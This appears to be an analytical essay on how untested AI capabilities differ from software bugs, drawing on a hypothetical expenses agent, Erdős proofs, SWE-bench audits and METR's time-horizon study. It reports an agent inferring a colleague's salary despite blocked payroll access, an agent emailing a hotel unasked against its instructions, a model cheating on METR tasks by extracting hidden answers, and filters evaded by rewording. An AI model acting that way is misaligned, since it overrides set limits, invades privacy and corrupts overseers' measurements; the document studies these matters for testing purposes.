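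Other people checked the proof. Barreto saw that the result was special and alerted experts. Lichtman called the raw proof "quite poor" and said that it took an expert to work out what it meant. He and Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, then shortened it. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) credits the initial proof to an "autonomous run" of the model, and its authors take responsibility for the final text. For a related theorem in the same paper, people contributed the main chain of divisors and suggested two of the lemmas, and the model assisted. The company Math Inc. has put a version of the proof of 1196 into a form that a computer can check. That matters because not all the authors are independent of OpenAI, which Alexeev gives as his address and Barreto has said he will join.

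So Price chose the problem but did not supply the mathematics. On other problems, people have often contributed much more. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts entries on a public list of AI contributions to Erdős problems, using data to the end of June 2026. By one count, 116 entries involve significant collaboration between people and AI, and 57 are solutions by AI alone with no comparable earlier work. By another count, the figures are 132 and 61.

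Luck played a part in the choice of problem. A Google DeepMind team ran its agent on 353 formal statements of open Erdős problems and resolved nine, or 2.5%. If users had the same chance on each problem and tried 100, they would have a 92% chance of at least one success to announce. Adamczewski and Bloom tried to measure the failures as well in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom chose 68 of the most interesting and difficult open conjectures, and five AI models each got one attempt at every conjecture, with a $300 limit. GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% of them and the other four models resolved none. The models had to write computer-checkable proofs, so the scores may understate their mathematical ability.

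Luck is a much worse explanation for the proof itself, because nobody guesses a correct argument of that length. Alexeev and colleagues also mention several proofs of the same theorem that Arb Research generated with GPT-5.4, though these may not have been independent of Price's success. The evidence of repeatability is better for another problem. Huang (2026), in *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, built a simple scaffold that has the model plan a proof, write it and review it. The model produced a correct disproof in seven of eight separate trials, and in the eighth it identified a gap in its own argument. Mathematicians had already disproved the conjecture, so Huang knew that a disproof existed, whereas Price could not have known that 1196 had a proof.

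OpenAI knew before Price's result that its models could do hard mathematics. In July 2025, one of its experimental models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That November, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reported that GPT-5 had found forgotten solutions to Erdős problems and contributed an idea towards solving problem 848. There is no public sign that OpenAI had tried GPT-5.4 Pro on problem 1196, and since the company announces its mathematical successes, it would probably have announced this one. The untested capability therefore seems to be proving this particular conjecture, not proving theorems in general.

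### A salary that neither source states

Users can also find untested capabilities by combining tools that already work well separately. Suppose the company has blocked the expenses agent from the payroll files, and testers have confirmed that it can't open them. An employee asks why the design department's staff costs went up in May. The agent works through the question as follows.

1. It opens a budget spreadsheet that gives each department's total salaries by month. Design paid €61,400 in April and €61,560 in May.
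2. It runs a line of code that subtracts one total from the other and gets €160.
3. It searches the mailbox for news about pay in the design department and finds a message congratulating Marta on a 4% rise from 1 May.
4. It searches for other rises, bonuses, new staff and departures in those two months, and finds none.
5. It divides €160 by 0.04, which gives €4,000, and replies that costs went up because Marta's monthly salary rose from €4,000 to €4,160.

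The block on payroll data stopped the agent from looking up the salary, but the agent still worked it out from the spreadsheet, which contains no names, and the email, which contains no amount in euros.

The method needs favourable circumstances and is easiest to use on a small department with few changes of staff. If two people in the department had received rises that month, the agent would have had one equation with two unknown salaries. If the email had rounded the rise to the nearest whole per cent, Marta's old salary could have been anything from about €3,560 to €4,570.

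Privacy researchers have studied similar leaks. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) defines compositional privacy leakage in systems with several agents, where someone can learn a sensitive fact only by combining outputs that are harmless separately. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) distinguishes this from inference, where someone can deduce a fact from a single response. Marta's case differs slightly from both because the agent combines the sources itself and states the result outright. Leaks are harder to notice when the assistant only hints at the fact. *InferPriv* (2026) tests for these in assistants that arrange things like travel and meals. A second model reads only the assistant's message and guesses a sensitive fact about the user, such as an illness. The paper finds that checking only for facts the assistant states openly can substantially understate the risk.

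The company could have tested every pair and triple of the agent's four tools and still missed the leak of Marta's salary, because the leak depends on which files the agent happens to open. A tester who thought of this leak could check in an afternoon whether the agent got the salary right by luck. The tester would ask about other months and departments where the true salaries are known.

The employee in this example asked a question about costs without supplying any figures or a method. The company knew that its agent could search email, read spreadsheets and subtract, but had never tested the three together on a question about pay. The salary was already exposed, since a person with access to the same spreadsheet and mailbox could have worked it out in a few minutes, but with the agent an employee can learn a colleague's salary without meaning to.

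## How an untested capability differs from a software bug

If the expenses agent tells an employee what Marta earns, someone at the company will probably report a bug, even though every part of the agent worked as its makers intended. The search found the right message, the spreadsheet opened, and the arithmetic was correct. Engineers have precise terms for what goes wrong in a computer system, and these help to decide whether "bug" is the right word.

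### A rounding bug, step by step

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides a widely used set of definitions. A system's function is what people intend it to do, and its service is what its users get from it. A failure occurs when the service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, such as a wrong number in memory. A fault is the cause of an error, and "bug" is the everyday word for a fault in software.

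Suppose the company adds a currency converter to the expenses agent. The company requires it to convert each receipt at the day's exchange rate, correct to the cent, but the programmer's code rounds the rate to two decimal places before multiplying, instead of rounding only the final amount.

The fault is the line of code that rounds exchange rates to two decimal places. It does no harm on a day when a US dollar costs exactly €0.86, because rounding leaves the rate unchanged. Avižienis and colleagues call such a fault dormant. Then an employee asks whether the company has reimbursed her for a hotel bill of 2,400 Swedish kronor in Stockholm, and the converter rounds the rate from €0.0874 per krona to €0.09. The fault is now active, and the wrong rate in memory is called an error.

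The converter multiplies and returns €216.00 instead of €209.76. At this point the converter has failed, but the agent as a whole has not. The scaffold adds €216.00 to the text, and the model compares it with the €209.76 that the accounts department has paid. The agent then fails too, by telling the employee that the company still owes her €6.24.

An error doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. If the employee had asked whether the hotel cost less than the company's limit of €250, the agent would have answered correctly even with the same wrong amount. A system may also overwrite a wrong value before using it. A fault can therefore stay in a program for years while users see only right answers.

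The salary case has no such chain of wrong values. The €160 increase, the 4% rise and the old salary of €4,000 were all true. If the agent's state contained an error, it was that a true salary was present in a conversation with the wrong person. Whether that counts as an error depends on whether the reply failed to meet the company's requirements.

### Whether a requirement was broken

The converter broke one of the company's written requirements. The company also had a written rule about pay, which barred the agent from opening payroll files, and the agent obeyed it.

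An agent can obey the rule and still fail under Avižienis and colleagues' definition of failure, which is based on the system's function rather than its written specification. If a service complies with the specification but is unacceptable to users, the fault lies in the specification, which omits something or describes it wrongly. People may realise only afterwards that they didn't want the result, so failures can be "subjective and disputable". The company blocked the payroll files to keep salaries private. If privacy was part of the agent's intended function, the reply about Marta was a failure caused by a specification that covered the files but not the information in them.

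An engineer could extend this reasoning to every untested capability and argue that if a capability surprises a company, the company should have written a requirement about it. Each surprise would then be a specification fault, and capability overhang would be a new name for an old kind of bug. Avižienis and colleagues complain about the "unnecessarily confusing introduction" of supposedly new concepts in their own field. They also warn that components bought from outside may come with incomplete specifications, which is true of a rented language model.

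The view works well for Marta's salary but badly for the agent's ability to compare supplier invoices with contracts. When an employee asks for that comparison and gets a correct list of overcharges, there is no failure for a missing requirement to have caused. A specification complete enough to include invoice comparisons would also have to include limericks, chess openings and everything else the model can do, and the company couldn't write it without first discovering all those capabilities.

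A better version of the view relies on a single requirement that the agent answer questions about expenses and do nothing else. The company can write this requirement without knowing what the agent can do, and an agent that compares invoices would violate it. A cautious company might well want such a rule.

But the fault would then be in whatever let the request through, such as the standing instructions or a filter, not in the ability to compare invoices. The rule also helps little with capabilities that the agent may use for its proper job. The employee who learned Marta's salary had asked why staff costs went up, a question close enough to expenses that many filters would allow it.

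Bugs and untested capabilities therefore differ in kind. A bug is a failure to meet a requirement, written or not, whereas an untested capability is something users can get from an agent that testers did not, whether or not it violates a requirement. The salary reply was arguably both, the rounding was only a bug, and the invoice comparison was only an untested capability.

A bug can cause an overhang. For example, a scaffold might lose the image of a scanned receipt, leading testers to conclude that the agent can't read scanned receipts.

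The car industry has already had to deal with hazards that no malfunction causes. For example, a car whose sensors and software all work as designed can brake hard because the system mistakes an overhead metal sign for an obstacle. The international standard ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, so it excludes this case. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality" and attributes them to insufficient performance, an insufficient specification, or misuse that the maker could have foreseen.

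ISO 21448 is good evidence that engineers need to look for danger in systems that aren't broken. It is weaker evidence that such danger involves no fault, because Avižienis and colleagues would count an insufficient specification as a fault. The standard deals largely with things that a car does badly, such as recognising a sign, whereas the expenses agent was good at working out a salary. The closest parallel is how the standard sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Car makers have to reduce the unknown hazardous ones. An agent's untested capabilities would include both hazardous and harmless unknowns.

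### Whether the cause is in an identifiable place

The rounding bug is in one line of code. If a programmer corrects that line, the wrong amounts stop and everything else stays the same.

The company could have prevented the reply about Marta by combining small departments in the budget spreadsheet, removing the email about her rise, or denying the agent access to either source. Under Avižienis and colleagues' definitions, the company could call its original decision to give the agent both sources a deliberate fault, meaning a choice that seemed sensible and that people recognise as a fault only after a failure. None of the three changes would remove the agent's ability to combine a total with a percentage, which it could still use on other files.

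Ordinary software can also fail without any single component being at fault. Telephone companies met this problem when they began to sell features such as call forwarding and call screening. Suppose Anna's phone service blocks her from calling Carl. She dials Ben, who forwards his calls to Carl, and the exchange connects her to Carl. The screening feature checked the number she dialled, and the forwarding feature forwarded the call, both as designed. Engineers called this the feature interaction problem. To solve it, they had to decide which feature should take priority.

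Agents have similar interactions. They can load "skills", which are reusable instructions that developers package for particular kinds of work, such as editing spreadsheets. *SkillFusion* (2026) identifies three types of interaction between skills that are active together and reports lower performance under each. A single skill can also do harm. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) attributes some failures to skills that don't apply to the situation, and some wasted effort to skills that prescribe too much procedure.

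Somebody wrote each telephone feature and each skill, so an engineer can compare two of them to look for conflicts. The ability to infer Marta's salary from a rise in a department's costs came from training instead, and an engineer can't yet identify the weights that produce it.

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes replacing the model with a stand-in that returns prepared outputs, a technique programmers call mocking. The model's part of the run is then the same every time, which makes the cause of a failure easier to find. This kind of test could catch the rounding bug. The stand-in would output a call to convert 2,400 kronor, and the tester would check that the converter returns €209.76. But the test could never reveal that the agent can work out a salary, because the stand-in returns only what the tester prepared.

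Such tests are still useful, because agents have plenty of ordinary bugs. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists many kinds, including tools that crash or time out, settings that don't carry over between components, and messages that don't reach the right agent.

Bugs are currently much easier to locate than the sources of untested capabilities, but this is a difference of degree. Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, so identifying one takes judgement even in ordinary software. The telephone engineers used such judgement when they chose which feature to change. Better methods for inspecting weights could also make the sources of a model's abilities easier to find.

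### Whether it can be reproduced

Reproducibility does not reliably separate software bugs from untested capabilities, because many bugs are also hard to reproduce. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault solid if people can reliably trigger it, and elusive if they can't. A currency converter has a solid fault if it turns 2,400 kronor into €216.00 instead of €209.76 every time the rate is €0.0874 per krona. An elusive fault may cause trouble only when a system is very busy, or after a rare combination of requests and internal conditions. Avižienis and colleagues report that most of the faults left in large, complex software after development are elusive.

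Agents add variation of their own. Suppose an employee asks ten times why the design department's costs went up. In three runs the agent works out Marta's salary, and in seven it reports only that costs rose by €160. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure the consistency of outcomes on a task as

$$(2p-1)^2$$

where $p$ is the share of runs that succeed. The measure is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. If revealing the salary counts as success, the agent scores 0.16. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

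Rabanser and colleagues applied this and 11 other measures to 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. If that continues, newer agents will have more abilities that work only on some attempts.

An ability that works in three runs out of ten is enough to matter, because an employee can ask again. A bug that causes failures 30% of the time is also fairly easy for a programmer to trace, because a few repetitions will usually reproduce it.

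Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, found that failures in two groups of released products took fewer conditions to trigger than failures in software still under development. They did not clearly find that the bugs left after release were the hard ones to trigger, though testers should probably have removed the easy ones. One of their examples is the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost in 1996 because its horizontal velocity was higher than that of Ariane 4. The software had worked on the older rocket. It failed when engineers used it under conditions nobody had adequately tested, which is also how many untested capabilities come to light.

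The difference in reproducibility between software bugs and untested capabilities is therefore one of degree, and the two overlap a lot. The salary reply is harder to reproduce than the rounding bug but easier to reproduce than many crashes.

### Whether test coverage can be measured

Programmers can measure how much of a program their tests exercise. Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that run in at least one test. Branch coverage is the share of possible decision outcomes that occur in at least one test. Suppose the currency converter has 40 statements. A test that converts $100 at exactly €0.86 per dollar might run all 40 and return the right answer. Statement coverage would then be 100%, but the test would have missed the converter's rounding bug.

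Complete coverage can still miss bugs because the same statement can give a right result for one value and a wrong one for another. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, described a machine at his university that could multiply any two 27-bit whole numbers. There are $2^{54}$ such pairs, or about 18 million billion. At some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent.

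His remark also applies to capabilities, because a success can show that an agent has a capability but failures can't show that it lacks one. The remark is a little too strong for both bugs and capabilities. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that testers can check every input to a function that has only a few, and that a test rules out a bug for the inputs it covers. Similarly, a tester could check everything an agent does, allowing for variation between runs, if the agent only ever sorted the same 50 receipts, but few people would pay for such a limited agent.

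Testers who treat a machine as a black box can only sample its behavior, so Dijkstra wanted programmers to use its internal structure. A programmer who reads the converter's code can see that it rounds the rate before multiplying, and knows without running it that many amounts will be wrong. For some programs, a programmer can prove that the result is right for every input.

Nobody can yet read a model's weights that way. To find out whether an agent can deduce salaries, a tester has to run it on that task. The lack of a readable structure is a bigger obstacle than the lack of a coverage percentage, since a coverage percentage would not have revealed the rounding bug.

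*Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) nevertheless proposes coverage measures for agents, based on which agents the tests reach, which permitted and restricted tools they exercise, and which handovers between agents they include. Success on whole tasks is not a reliable sign of good coverage, according to the paper. The expenses company's tests could do very well on these criteria, using all the agent's tools and confirming that the agent can't open the payroll files, without ever including a question that leads to someone's salary.

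*AgentAssay* (2026) combines five kinds of coverage, including coverage of tools and of the models the agent should work with, into a single percentage that can hide a serious gap. The percentage is the geometric mean of the five scores (the fifth root of their product), so it is zero if testers completely neglect one kind. But if they test only two of four intended models and get full marks on everything else, it is still about 87%.

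*Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) uses a language model to list chains of tool calls that a user might plausibly trigger, and then to work out how each could lead to harm. This method can cover more of the variety of real use than benchmarks usually do, but the list still depends on what the model proposes.

Programmers also judge tests by planting faults and counting how many the tests catch. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports such an experiment with agents, in which the tests caught an average of 28 of 32 agents with faulty prompts and 17 of 29 with faulty tools. A developer could judge capability tests in a similar way, by training a model in an obscure skill and seeing whether testers who don't know about it find it. The result would depend heavily on which skill the developer chose, and deliberately taught skills may be easier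 or harder to find than those a model picks up by itself.

According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), there is no widely accepted standard for deciding when an agent has been tested enough. Statement and branch coverage miss behaviour such as the agent's choice of tools, its use of memory and how it carries out a task over many steps. Practitioners rely on judgements that differ from project to project.

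Developers often leave even the testable parts of an agent untested. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined decisions that agent harness code makes based on the model's output. Of 98 decisions that control how the agent's work proceeds, existing tests fully covered 14 and left 62 uncovered. They fully covered 15 of the 30 decisions that enforce policies. All of these decisions are made in ordinary code, so the difficulty of understanding neural networks doesn't explain the low coverage.

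Test coverage for agents also differs from coverage for ordinary software in degree, because coverage has never measured everything a program might do. Testers can count a program's statements, but they cannot usefully count all the situations in which it will run. With an agent, they can count the tools and the lines of the scaffold, but these account for less of what the agent can do than statements do for a program.

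### How many conditions have to coincide

Software testers have found a partial workaround for the huge number of possible inputs. Kuhn and colleagues asked how many conditions must be true at once to trigger a failure. For a microwave oven that fails only when its power is on "High" and its timer is set to 20 minutes, the number is two.

One study compared 329 error reports from a large NASA data system with the findings of earlier studies. In an earlier study of medical device recalls, testing every pair of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complicated failure needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and no failure needed more than six. The 97% figure covers only the 109 recalls, out of 342, whose reports had enough detail. Reports of complicated failures may more often have been too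 vague to include.

The finding can save a tester a lot of work. A device with 20 settings and ten possible values for each has $10^{20}$ combinations. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 tests could include every combination of values for any four settings, because each test covers 4,845 groups of four. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls the pattern the interaction rule. NIST recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance, but notes that this doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

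If a similar rule held for agents, testers could find many more of their capabilities with a reasonable amount of work. Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for agents. One study that Kuhn and colleagues cite comes fairly close. It tested software that planned a spacecraft's operations without human help, though that software was an expert system, a much older kind of AI than a language model. Testing all pairs of input values found over 80% of the bugs that affected whether the planner found a correct plan, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces.

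*M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) provides more recent evidence from models that answer questions about pictures. Wan and Wang altered 1,500 picture-question pairs, using five kinds of change to the picture, such as blurring, and five to the question, such as misspelling. Each change had four strengths, which makes 400 combinations. In one case, the answer stayed correct after either a slight blur or a few misread letters, but the two together changed it from "black" to "brown".

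For two Qwen models, 26 to 29% of the questions that passed under each change alone failed under at least one combination of changes. Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on those questions failed, so an average score would have made the problem look tiny. About 90% of the failures happened again when Wan and Wang reran the tests, so most of them were probably not due to chance.

Testing pairs worked less well here than in ordinary software. A set of 25 tests that covered all pairs of factor values found only 53 to 57% of the affected questions. Trying the strongest changes first found 65 to 68%, and using an order learned from other models' failures found about 80%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 97% for medical devices, because Wan and Wang had excluded every question that failed under a single change. Their experiment also had only four factors, the kind and strength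 of each of two changes, so it could not have found failures that need five or six factors.

*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) reports that in 67% of failed runs by groups of agents, something went wrong at two or more of four stages. This figure does not show how many conditions caused each failure, since a single bad search result at the start could spoil all the later stages.

Other researchers are adapting combinatorial testing to AI. *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, by Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, applies it to language models, and NIST (2024) has a project with Virginia Tech on AI systems more generally. Most of this work is aimed at finding combinations that make a system fail, whereas finding an untested capability means looking for combinations that make an agent succeed.

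The number of conditions needed to reveal a capability seems to vary a lot among the known discoveries. One change, adding "Let's think step by step", was enough to reveal that a model could solve many more arithmetic problems. For the agent to work out Marta's salary, about five conditions had to hold, which is within the range of NIST's rule. The agent needed access to both the budget and the mailbox, the budget had to list the department separately, the email had to give a percentage, only one person's pay could have changed, and the employee had to ask about the right month.

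Still, combination testing would probably have missed the salary leak. Testers have to list the factors before combining them, and anyone who thought to list "an email that gives a percentage rise" would already be close to finding the leak. Kuhn and colleagues also limit their argument to software whose inputs have few distinct values and whose behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. An agent meets neither condition, because it accepts any text and works through long sequences of events.

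Researchers could still collect capabilities that users have discovered, remove one part of each successful setup at a time, and count the parts the agent can't do without. If the count were usually one or two, testers could find many capabilities by varying a few parts of the setup, but if it were often ten, a systematic search would miss most capabilities.

### Whether the finding is unwanted

A bug is unwelcome to whoever set the requirement, but not necessarily to everyone. The employee who stayed in Stockholm may be happy to receive an extra €6.24, but the converter is still faulty because it doesn't meet the company's requirement.

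People can also come to rely on a bug. Suppose another program in the company reads the converter's krona amounts and subtracts about 3% to make up for the rounding. When the programmer corrects the converter, the other program's results become wrong. Hyrum Wright, a software engineer at Google, observed that once a system has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviors, whatever its makers have promised. Programmers call this Hyrum's law.

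Unplanned behaviour can eventually become a requirement. In 2016, version 3.6 of the main program for running Python code began to keep the entries of a dictionary, a kind of lookup table, in the order they were added. Python's developers described this as a detail that programmers should not rely on, but they guaranteed it from version 3.7, released in 2018. Only after that guarantee would losing the order have been a bug.

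An agent's untested capabilities can change status in the same way. *The Phantom Skill*, a personal blog post, describes a scheduling agent that a customer uses to arrange meetings in a mixture of English and Japanese, which nobody on the team had planned or tested. The post argues that such a skill is neither a bug nor quite a feature, and that customers may build their work on it before anyone checks it. A new version of the model could then remove the skill without the company noticing. The post doesn't measure how often untested skills disappear. Its one figure is for a behaviour that a team did test, resistance to prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). After a model upgrade, the team's score on the same tests fell from 94% to 71%. An untested skill could get worse by as much without the company noticing, and Hyrum's law gives good reason to expect that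 some customer will depend on it.

Office software had surprising capabilities long before language models. The computer scientist Felienne Hermans used ordinary Excel formulas to build a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can in principle run any program. In 2017 Tom Wildenhain, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, built one in PowerPoint from shapes, links and animations, although someone has to keep clicking to make it run. In both cases the software still met its requirements. Most people who heard about these discoveries were amused, but a company that had banned programming tools and allowed office software might have been concerned.

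These examples show that untested capabilities are not unique to AI. But a spreadsheet computes only the formulas someone has written, so a user who wants it to do something new has to do most of the thinking, whereas the employee who learned Marta's salary only typed one question. Agents make such capabilities much easier to find and use. This is a difference of degree, but an important one for a company trying to control what its staff can do.

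### Which differences are fundamental

The table compares the two examples and classifies the general difference between bugs and untested capabilities.

| Question | Rounding bug | Marta's salary | General difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it break a requirement? | Yes, a written one | Arguably, an unwritten one | Kind |
| Is the cause in an identifiable place? | One line of code | Spread over files, permissions and weights | Degree |
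| Can testers reproduce it? | Every time, at the same rate and amount | In some runs | Degree |
| Can testers measure coverage? | For the code, but not for every input | For the tools, but not for every task | Degree |
| Is it unwanted? | By the company | By the company and probably Marta | Kind, because it depends on the requirement |

Better tools could greatly reduce the three differences of degree. Suppose researchers learned to read a model's abilities from its weights, make every run repeatable, and list the tasks an agent can do. The expenses company would then know before release that its agent could compare invoices with contracts and work out some people's salaries. The company would still have to decide which of these abilities it wanted, and until it did, nobody could say whether the agent had a fault.

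## Telling faults from capabilities in practice, and responding to each

An employee asks the expenses agent to check a hotel invoice. The agent finds that the hotel charged €45 too much, and it emails the hotel to demand a refund. The finance manager learns about the email when the money arrives. Before she can respond sensibly, she needs to know what kind of surprise this is, and four questions can help her sort it:

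1. Did anything break a requirement?
2. Which component would have to change to prevent a repeat?
3. Could the agent already do this in another setup?
4. Did anyone ask for it?

The standing instructions tell the agent to write only to staff, so the email broke a written requirement. The permissions should have enforced this rule, but they let the agent write to any address. This is a fault, a defect that can make a system depart from its required behaviour, and an engineer can correct it in a few minutes by changing the permissions.

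To find out whether the ability is new, a tester can ask last month's version of the agent to write refund letters for ten overcharged invoices. If the letters are good, the agent already had the ability and nobody had tested it. If the old version fails, and the company has since changed both the model and the scaffold, the tester can put the old model into the new scaffold. Suppose the success rate was 10% with the old model and scaffold and is 80% with the new ones. If the old model reaches 75% in the new scaffold, it had a large overhang, provided that users could have built such a scaffold. If it stays at 10%, the ability depends on the new model's weights.

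A good letter to the hotel is evidence of the agent's capability, but sending it unasked is evidence of its propensity to act that way. If the agent writes to the hotel unasked in six of 200 ordinary invoice checks that contain overcharges, the estimated rate is about 3%, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%.

The refund email therefore involves a fault, an untested capability and a propensity, and correcting the permissions fixes only the fault. The agent may still message colleagues about overcharges they never asked about, even with outside addresses blocked. People can also disagree about the answers to the questions. If the standing instructions had not mentioned outsiders, the manager might have seen the email as a failure and the employee as good service.

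### Tests that rejected correct solutions

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies have widely used to compare models. Each problem comes from a real open-source project. The model receives the project's code and a description of what needs fixing, then writes a change. Hidden tests check whether the change is right.

By early 2026 progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the problems. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 problems (59.4%).

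In 49 of the 82, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests loaded a function by a name that wasn't in the description, so a program that did the same job with a different function name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for work beyond what was described. One description covered a single fault, but the original programmers had fixed three together and the tests checked all three. The other seven had various other flaws.

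This case is clear under the four questions. The tests were required to accept any correct solution and did not, so either the tests or the descriptions have to change. The models had been asked to do exactly this work, so propensity is not a factor. The same code would pass corrected tests without any new prompt or tool, so a fault in the benchmark had hidden a capability. Strictly, this is a measurement error and not an overhang, because the agent completed the task in the testers' own setup, but anyone who reads only the score will still underrate the model.

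The 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything else and none of these would score about 84%. A score of 81% doesn't show that a model was nearly perfect, however, because OpenAI also found that all the leading models it tested had seen some of the problems or solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that setting from the project's later history. Faulty tests lowered scores and memorised solutions raised them, but the audit doesn't show which effect was larger. The 59.4% figure also applies only to problems that o3 often failed, which are the most likely to have bad tests.

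### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

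| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The model violated one requirement by breaking the rules of the tasks, and the environment violated another by failing to keep the answers hidden. METR could close the loopholes. It could also reword its instructions, since it believes prompts and task wording influence how often a model cheats. OpenAI could train the model to cheat less. Nobody had asked the model to cheat, so how often it did so reflects a propensity, although finding the loopholes also took skill.

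It is harder to say whether the model could have done the same tasks honestly. Counting these attempts as failures gives a cautious minimum, because the model might have solved some by permitted means. Counting them as successes measures what the model can get past a grader, which matters to someone worried about break-ins but not to a customer whose work has no hidden answer to find. Leaving them out means assuming the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on similar ones, and it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The top of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, so it sets no practical limit.

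METR regards none of the three figures as robust. It concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. This is reasonable as a general judgement but weak evidence against an overhang, because the other benchmarks could have missed the same abilities and a trend can't reveal an ability that departs from it. OpenAI also had to approve the publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

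In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations had let its models reach real organisations. It therefore had to repair the fault in its test setup and examine the models' own propensities.

### Repairing a fault and checking the repair

Programmers can usually confirm that they have repaired a fault. SWE-bench uses two kinds of test for this, and both would suit the expenses agent's currency converter. One kind fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code. Here, it would convert 2,400 kronor at €0.0874 each and check that the result is €209.76. The other kind, a regression test, should pass both before and after the repair, which confirms that nothing else has broken. It would catch the effect on the company's other program, which subtracts 3% to make up for the rounding.

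The repair also works however an employee words the question, because every conversion passes through the same line of code.

One clean rerun does little to prove a fault is gone if it appeared only in some runs. If it appeared in 30% of runs and is still there, the chance of ten clean runs in a row is only 3%. If it appeared in 1% of runs, the tester needs about 300 clean runs in a row to bring that chance down to 5%.

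Replacing a faulty test can also introduce new faults. After its audit, OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, of the 731 public problems in SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken, and a panel of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit with a lower estimate, that 15 to 24% of the problems are unsolvable.

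The two figures measure different things because OpenAI's count includes tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers saw this as the most common issue in 9.4% of the problems. If 30% of the problems are broken, at least 10 percentage points of the best score, 80%, came from broken problems. Failing a test on this benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability, and passing is not always good evidence that it has one.

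### Limiting a capability

A company can't patch the expenses agent's ability to work out Marta's salary, because no line of code contains it. The company can make the ability harder to use in several ways, but none of them removes it completely.

**Permissions.** Denying the agent access to the budget spreadsheet stops this calculation whatever the employee types. The agent can still combine other sources, such as a total for bonuses and a message about who received one, so the company has to anticipate each route separately. The restriction also blocks useful work. Suppose 40 of the 300 test questions need the spreadsheet and the agent used to get 36 of them right. Without access, its overall success rate falls from 90% to 78%. Merging small departments in the spreadsheet would block less useful work, because the agent could still answer most questions about spending.

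**Refusals.** The company can instruct the model to decline questions about pay or add a filter that checks questions and replies, and the model's developer can train it to refuse. These measures all leave the ability in the model's weights. They also depend on recognising a forbidden request, and people can ask for the same information in many ways. A filter that blocks "What does Marta earn?" does not stop an employee from asking why staff costs went up in May.

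Blocking one prompt leaves others that work, because many different wordings can lead the model through the same steps. Refusal training covers the wordings in its examples and others that the model treats as similar. Suppose 50 wordings lead to the salary and the safeguard catches each with a probability of 95%, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one gets through is $1-0.95^{50}$, or 92%. Real wordings resemble each other, so the true chance may be lower, but a person who wants the answer can keep trying.

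A stricter filter catches more of these requests but also blocks more harmless ones. If the agent receives 10,000 questions a day and ten are attempts to find out someone's salary, a filter that catches 95% of those ten and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest will stop nine or ten harmful requests and about 200 harmless ones. The company may decide that this is too many mistaken refusals to protect salaries, but most people would accept many more to prevent the agent from helping with a biological weapon.

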